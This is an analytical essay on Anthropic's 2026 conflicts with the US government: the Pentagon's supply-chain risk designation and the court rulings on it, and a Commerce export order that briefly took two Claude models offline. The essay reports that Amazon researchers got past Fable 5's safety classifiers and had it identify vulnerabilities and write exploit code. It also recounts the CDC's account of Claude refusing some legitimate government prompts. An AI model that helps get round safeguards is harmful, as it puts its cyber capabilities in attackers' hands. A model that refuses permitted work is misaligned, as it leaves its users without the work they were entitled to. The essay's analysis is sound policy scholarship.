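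It is less clear whether the replacements were worse. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government computers could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. But that official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, and a better model would not have fixed those problems.

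The change gave the military the redundancy that Michael had wanted, though it could have had that without the designation. In September he added that any single supplier might fall behind its rivals, a reason for redundancy unrelated to the quarrel.

Other parts of the government were meanwhile seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and offered it for defensive work. By mid-month, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it too. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. Although the Pentagon had alternatives to Claude from rival companies, Mythos gave officials a new reason to deal with Anthropic.

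### The bargaining test with real figures

The executives' estimates make it possible to apply the bargaining test to Anthropic's refusal. Suppose Anthropic was certain in February that the government would carry out its threats (*q* = 1), and that Rao's "multiple billions" meant $3 billion in revenue, with $500 million from the public sector and the rest from private customers. The chances given below of a ban surviving in court are assumptions, chosen to reflect how weak the legal case for the broadest ban was.

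| In millions of dollars | Loss if the measure stands (*L*) | Chance that it stands (*s*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | 150 | 100% | 150 |
| Other public sector revenue | 350 | 50% | 175 |
| Private customers | 2,500 | 10% | 430 |
| Total | 3,000 | | 755 |

The figure for private customers includes $200 million that Anthropic would lose before a ruling even if it won, based on the deals that Smith described:

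(10% × $2,500 million) + (90% × $200 million) = $430 million

The total of $755 million is about 5% of Anthropic's run rate in mid-February, and the run rate grew by more than six times that amount in the few weeks before March 3. On these assumptions, Anthropic should have refused if it thought yielding would cost more than $755 million in lost staff, damaged reputation and abandoned principles. It plausibly put the cost higher, since it told the court that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it.

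The calculation leaves out the small chance of a disaster. If Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's post, Anthropic might have lost most of its $380 billion value. Even a 1% chance of losing all of it would add $3.8 billion to the expected loss, five times the total in the table. Anthropic could give that possibility little weight because the ban had no legal basis and the Pentagon would have hurt itself badly by forcing two of its main cloud suppliers to choose between it and Anthropic.

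The government's decision to act is harder to explain. The Pentagon had no substitute for Claude in use yet on its classified networks, and a war was about to start. Losing Claude would have done it great harm (a very high *C*), so the test predicts that it would hold back. It acted anyway because the phase-out let Hegseth punish Anthropic that day and postpone most of the military harm until OpenAI, xAI and Google could take over.

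Anthropic had made that easier by promising the day before to help with any transition. On March 5 it offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers. Threatening to stop during a war would have raised *C*, but it would also have confirmed the Pentagon's fear of depending on a supplier that might withdraw, and it could have revived the DPA threat. Anthropic gave up its strongest immediate source of leverage and relied on the courts and its other customers instead.

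## What the courts decided, March to December 2026

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic filed separate cases against the Pentagon in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In both, it argued that the government was punishing it for its views and had misused a supply chain law. It won the San Francisco case in August and lost the D.C. Circuit case in September.

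### Two laws with one label

Anthropic needed two cases because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon's letters of March 3 covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. Congress passed the first law in 2010 to protect the military's most sensitive computer systems from suppliers who might introduce counterfeit parts or malicious code. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the head of any federal agency a similar power.

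| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The defense secretary | The head of any executive agency, for that agency |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
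| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress; none to the supplier in advance | To the supplier, with 30 days to respond, though an agency can act first in an urgent case; also to Congress |
| What the agency can bar | The supplier's products in national security systems, including through subcontractors | The supplier's products in a wider range of information technology purchases, including through subcontractors |
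| Which court reviews it | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |

A company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Such petitions cover only decisions made under that law, so Anthropic challenged the other measures in San Francisco: the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order to federal agencies, and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

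The wording of the two laws mattered a great deal. One uses "adversary" and "subvert", which suggest an enemy who acts in secret, while the other uses "any person" and "manipulate", which could describe an American company that openly builds its product a certain way.

### The March injunction

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law until the court could decide the case.

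Lin gave examples of how far the measures reached beyond the military. In a passage reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she wrote that the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and that a company with a customer service chatbot built on Claude could not be a defense contractor. She reasoned that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. Emil Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

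The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Officials could move to other suppliers and take any other lawful step that had been open to them on February 27. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency pause, and the two sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Government lawyers had already told Lin that the designation under the 2010 law was narrow, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said contractors could still use Claude for private customers and other agencies. Contractors could even use it under a general license to write software for a military national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a secretly corrupted model could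 put flaws into the software it wrote.

### Retaliation for speech

Lin held a hearing on July 30, which Parloff (2026) followed in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. A judge grants summary judgment without a trial when the parties do not dispute any fact that could change the result.

Anthropic's main claim was retaliation under the First Amendment. It had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government replied that the dispute was about a contract and involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because the two sides were also arguing in public about how the government should use AI.

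To establish motive, she relied on what officials had written. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael wrote in his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that a manageable business dispute had become an unacceptable threat partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

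The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech. Its lawyers argued that a company that refused the terms quietly would have posed an equal risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument for two reasons. First, the lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed, so the company's refusal to sign could not fully explain the government's action. Second, the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, during which it gave the company a top-secret clearance and recorded no supply chain concern.

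Lin's first reason is stronger than her second. Hegseth had threatened the designation in his February ultimatum and imposed it when Anthropic refused. That sequence is as consistent with punishing Anthropic for refusing as with punishing it for speaking. But the dispute had been in the news since January, and punishment for refusing the terms does not explain the memorandum's complaint about the press.

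The government also argued that it has more freedom to act against contractors for their speech than against the general public. Courts do allow this when an agency ends or refuses a contract, and they weigh the agency's needs as a customer against the contractor's right to speak. Lin held that the rule did not apply because forbidding other companies to trade with Anthropic went far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even under this test, which is more lenient toward the government. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

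Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a research group aligned with Trump, argued against Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop buying from the supplier, which Lin's order allowed, but it does not explain why the arts endowment had to stop as well.

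### Missing notice and missing steps

Lin also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment right to due process. Before labeling an American company a security risk and barring it from government work, the government must normally tell the company why and let it respond. Officials can skip this step in an emergency, for example to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group moves it. Lin found no emergency here, because the government had shown no particular need to act quickly and the Pentagon controlled when it would install any future version of Claude.

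She relied partly on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies." The appeals court held that Hesai was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and reply in writing before the listing. A reply might have mattered for Anthropic. Michael had warned in his memorandum that the company could disable Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic could have explained that it had no means of doing so.

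Lin's third group of rulings concerned the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that break the law or lack a reasoned basis. She read the 2010 law as aimed at hidden acts such as sabotage and malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by insisting on its terms.

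The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules required. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he left this explanation out of the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it on the first business day after Hegseth had announced the decision.

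The government's lawyers argued that a less intrusive measure, using ordinary purchasing powers, would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin pointed out that the memorandum did not include this concern, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with suppliers the government has barred. But the argument deserved a fuller answer, because those rules exempt commercial products sold off the shelf, which might include some versions of Claude.

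Lin also held that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security, had acted unlawfully by cutting off Anthropic on Trump's order. She ruled for five others on that claim, including Commerce, Veterans Affairs and NASA, because the files did not show that they had made a final decision.

Anthropic cited the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure ruling to argue that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, but it lost that claim. Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned a few purchasing laws only in passing and had not shown that the president lacked any constitutional power to give the order. She noted that breaking a statute does not by itself violate the Constitution. The steel comparison was also weak on its facts, because Truman took control of private mills, whereas Trump told agencies to stop using a product. Lin found Trump's order unlawful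 on other grounds, namely the reason for it and the lack of notice.

Her ruling made the protection permanent. The government asked for a seven-day pause, and she refused because it had obeyed the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

### The appeals court in Washington

On April 8, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered Anthropic's challenge. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The court did agree to hear the case quickly.

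The panel was Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by Trump, and Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush. At the hearing on May 19, Katsas said the model might not work the way the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson thought Hegseth had gone much too far.

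Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic at this stage, and only one, filed by Thayer, supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, employees of OpenAI and Google, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Four technology trade associations filed a joint brief also backing Anthropic. The briefs showed how widely other companies and former officials feared the precedent, but they did not persuade the majority.

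On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing security work that the department considered necessary and allowed by contract (quoted in Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In his reading, a developer manipulates a model, whatever its motive, when it trains in restrictions that prevent the customer from using the model as intended. Restrictions adopted out of conscience can cause a mission to fail, as sabotage can.

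The majority gave great weight to that possible failure. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. He concluded that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, and that Hegseth had stayed within his powers. The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions.

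Anthropic had also complained that it did not get the notice the 2018 law normally requires. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) said it received the Pentagon's formal determination on March 19, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it. The majority treated the missing process as harmless, meaning it had not affected the outcome. Later events lend this some support. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation in the spring, after Anthropic had made its case in two courts, and did not withdraw it. But Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final. Officials are less likely to change their minds once they have publicly committed themselves, which is why the law requires notice first.

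Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The statute's wording gives her reading some support. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. Judges often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, and an openly stated restriction has little in common with sabotage.

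The majority's reading also has support in the text. Congress used "subvert" in 2010 and the more neutral "manipulate" in 2018, and it replaced "adversary" with "any person," which suggests that it wanted the newer law to reach further. But the reading is hard to limit, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and would therefore count as manipulating its products. An agency must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing milder would work, but the majority left those judgments largely to the agency.

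### Whether a supplier can alter a delivered model

During the litigation, the government changed its position on whether Anthropic could alter a model the Pentagon already had. On March 17, Michael declared under oath that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained how the Pentagon runs its own copy, he submitted a second declaration that discussed only the danger of new versions. By the summer, government lawyers no longer disputed that Anthropic lacked the ability to change a deployed model, and they told Lin that access to one was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

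A developer could still train a hidden weakness or a new refusal into the next model before delivery. Lin was not persuaded by this concern, because the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version with prompts that resemble real missions, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. It had also searched for malicious changes in the Anthropic technology it already used, and did not claim to have found any.

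Lin required evidence that Anthropic might sabotage a model. The D.C. Circuit majority asked whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, a lower standard that the unpredictability of AI helped him meet. Tests may not reveal that a model would refuse a task, but this is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. The government's case against Anthropic in particular depended on what the company might choose to do.

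The only documented case of Claude refusing government work was much less dramatic. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version, which declined some of its prompts. Nothing in the files suggests that the agency suspected bad faith. The episode supports both sides to some extent. Trained-in restrictions did interfere with legitimate work, as Katsas feared, but the agency noticed quickly and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

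The government also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about how the military had used Claude in an operation. The executive did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. The question is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with a future mission. But a refusal built into a model would not require anyone at the company to interfere, so the majority could find a risk without finding that Anthropic had ever obstructed the military.

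### Where the rulings conflict

The government can obey both courts' orders at the same time, because Lin's ruling stops it from using the 2010 law and the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets it use the 2018 law.

| Measure | Position after September 25 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Lin's ruling blocks it |
| Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic | Lin's ruling blocks it |
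| Designation under the 2010 law | Lin's ruling blocks it |
| Designation under the 2018 law | In force for Pentagon work |
| The Pentagon's choice to buy other models | Lawful throughout |

The courts also do not contradict each other on what a supply chain risk is, because they were interpreting definitions from different laws. A judge could consistently hold both that Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude under the 2018 law and that it was not an "adversary" who might "subvert" a military system under the 2010 law.

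The two courts disagreed about the Constitution, although both considered the same posts, the same negotiations and a designation signed on the same day. Lin found that the Pentagon acted to punish speech, and the D.C. Circuit majority found that it did not. They also disagreed about whether it mattered that Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. Lin would not assume that Hegseth would have ignored better information, but the majority was satisfied that the lack of a chance to respond made no difference. Part of the disagreement is due to the scope of the measures. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and an order to cut off all trade, which are much harder to explain as precautions than a designation limited to the Pentagon's own work.

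Lin's ruling helped Anthropic's business more than its loss in the D.C. Circuit hurt it. Lin's ruling protected the company's sales to civilian agencies and to defense contractors for their commercial work, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling affected military work that the Pentagon was already moving elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may matter more to other developers. The head of any agency can use the 2018 law, and a developer that openly refuses to remove a restriction now has less reason to expect its openness to protect it.

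### The request for a rehearing

After the September ruling, Hegseth posted that the court had "confirmed" Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The panel delayed the formal effect of its decision, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The delay gave Anthropic little relief, because the designation had remained in force since the court refused to suspend it in April.

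On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on November 18. A majority of the judges must agree to a rehearing, and appeals courts grant few such requests. If the full court takes the case, it would normally cancel the panel's judgment and decide the questions again. If it declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Pentagon can keep enforcing the designation in the meantime.

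## The export order that took two models offline, June 2026

On June 2, 2026, while Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon were pending, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI models before release. He had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

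In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." Officials also had 60 days to work with developers on a voluntary framework. A developer that took part could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would choose together.

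Developers did not have to take part, and Trump specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing or approval before release. But that disclaimer applied only to the new framework, and a later clause preserved every power that agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power to license exports. The 60 days ran until August 1, so when officials became alarmed about a model on June 11, they had no agreed threshold and no procedure to follow.

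### From release to shutdown, June 9 to 12

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general sale with AI-based filters called classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that a user who got past the edge of the blocked area would usually reach only harmless material.

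Security officials already distrusted Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

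Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. With certain prompts, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

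Reports conflict on whether Jassy volunteered this. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he brought it up on a call about something else, but a person familiar with the discussions told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

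On Friday morning Bessent met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof" (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*). Amodei then joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow.

The two sides describe that Friday differently. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that they asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have discussed the bypass at length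 without saying much about why it endangered the country.

The 90 minutes passed with the models still online. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to have a license to provide either model to any destination outside the United States or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. He cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported, but gave no supporting facts. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

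### Why a rule about foreigners stopped service to everyone

The deemed-export rule also covers foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking traffic from abroad. It could not serve a Canadian engineer in Chicago who lacked permanent residency, or an American in Toronto, who was not a "foreign person" but was at a foreign destination. Citizens and lawful permanent residents in the United States could still use the models, but Anthropic would have had to check which users qualified.

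Anthropic had no reliable way to identify foreign users in real time, and the order took effect immediately. A developer knows a customer's email address and payment details, but it may not know which employee is using a business account. Anthropic might have kept serving companies that could vouch for their staff if it had been given several weeks' notice. Because it had no notice, it had to either switch off the models or break the law whenever a foreigner used them.

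The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

### Whether using a model exports it

Commerce normally controls exports through public rules that list items and the destinations for which they need a license. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which it uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for a named item. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

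Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, in an analysis carried by Mondaq, thought that the models' reported hacking skills gave some factual basis for concern about diversion. But the risk of diversion to a few hostile countries does not obviously justify requiring a license for users elsewhere, such as a British hospital.

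The more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on servers the company controls. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department also told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

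Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control.

| What counts as the export | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees of Anthropic who handle them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Lutnick's letter covered whole models, not particular answers |
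| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as a service |

Only the broadest theory matches the order. The government could defend it by citing distillation, in which a rival trains a model on many of another model's answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of copying Claude's abilities this way. But the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that risk does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make every conversation with a model a release.

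Congress's actions also count against the order. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has. But together with the department's own opinions, it is strong evidence that Lutnick was claiming a new power.

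Lawyers disagreed about how a court would view the order. Rozenshtein thought its legal framework was at least plausible on its face, unlike that of the Pentagon's supply chain designation. Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and raised First Amendment questions. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. As in *Bernstein* and the Apple dispute, the government dropped a specific demand but still claimed the power to make it.

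### How dangerous the bypass was

Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Officials had some reason for alarm. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had warned Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards. Anthropic had also described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If the safeguards are the only barrier between the public and such a model, an official may want to act on the first sign of a gap, before anyone knows how big it is.

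Anthropic replied that the gap did not give access to anything dangerous. It found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the exploit succeeded, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

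The dispute depends partly on which test a government should use to decide whether to control a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two. Under an added-risk test, officials control a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other tools do not. Under a capability test, they can control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other tools have the same ability. The added-risk test avoids harming American companies for no benefit, but officials must know what every rival model can do. The capability test is easier to apply and lets officials act before an ability spreads, since they cannot reverse the spread afterward, but it could cover almost every frontier model.

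Anthropic has the better argument about the specific finding, because denying foreigners an exploit that a Chinese model can write achieves nothing. Anthropic's tests don't rule out that a persistent attacker could get further by the same route, but the government published no evidence that anyone had. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff had more confidence in the original safeguards than the commerce secretary did.

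Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass (recounted in Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). If they were right, this assessment could change, because misuse by a hostile state would be a much better reason for an emergency order than a laboratory demonstration. But Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

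The government's reported demand was also hard to meet. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say no model has such guardrails. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. That explains why the government acted only against Anthropic, but it leaves unclear what a future developer would have to prove on reaching that level.

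### Critics who wanted rules

Many critics of the order accepted that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it must be able to block advanced models in extraordinary situations, according to MeriTalk. He wanted clear rules that applied to every company and protected decisions from impulse and favoritism, and thought this order did not meet that standard. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market research group R Street Institute, rejected the method itself, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track.

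Public rulemaking takes months and the model was already in users' hands, so the government could fairly act quickly. That didn't justify keeping its reasons secret or leaving the end date open. Lutnick could have issued an emergency order that stated the danger, set a review date and told Anthropic what it had to fix. Hoefer notes that federal evaluators already test frontier models under agreements with the main developers. The government lacked a published standard linking particular test results to particular restrictions.

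Secrecy also made it harder to rule out a grudge as the motive for the order. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, writing that each day proved he had been right to expel Anthropic from his building. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick with concern that he appeared to be applying export powers in a significant new way (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

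### Why Anthropic obeyed and did not sue

Anthropic had refused the Pentagon in February and sued ten days after the blacklisting. In June, it kept Fable online while officials were only asking for a shutdown, then took it offline within five hours of receiving a legal order. It objected publicly but did not go to court before complying.

The penalties explain why Anthropic complied so quickly. A person who willfully violates the Export Control Reform Act can go to prison for up to 20 years, and Anthropic would have been violating the order for as long as foreigners kept using the models. In February, by contrast, Hegseth had mostly told other people not to deal with Anthropic, so the company could keep selling Claude to everyone else while it sued.

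Anthropic could still have sued while obeying the order, as the steelmakers did in 1952. But the act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law behind several of Judge Lin's later rulings for Anthropic. A lawsuit would have had to show that Lutnick exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. Suing also might not have been any faster than talking. Anthropic had waited 17 days for its injunction in March, and Commerce lifted the export controls after 18.

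Talks also looked promising. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks wrote that the problem should be easy to resolve. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, and a long fight over whether the government could switch off its best product would have worried investors.

Anthropic's views also made a lawsuit awkward. In an essay published days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated the company's support for such a power, provided Congress created a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. Anthropic could have argued in court that the export act was the wrong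 law. But opponents would have quoted Amodei's essay, and a victory might have weakened a power he wanted the government to have.

Anthropic also had much less to lose by yielding this time (a low *Y* in the bargaining test). The Pentagon had asked it to give up restrictions that the company considered part of its purpose. Lutnick's order cost Anthropic sales, but the company could supply a better classifier without abandoning a principle.

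### The partial exemption and Fable's return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later led meetings with Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this arrangement reduced friction.

On June 26 Lutnick sent Brown a second letter that cited "significant progress" and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of trusted partners, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick had replaced a test of each user's nationality with a list of organizations, which Anthropic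 could actually enforce. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could check a short list of users but not the public.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable now rejected harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and passed blocked requests to an older model.

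Anthropic announced several commitments to the government at the same time:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they could test both before broad release.
- It would quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
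- It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The scale would help officials tell a minor flaw from an emergency, though developers would have an interest in how strict it was.

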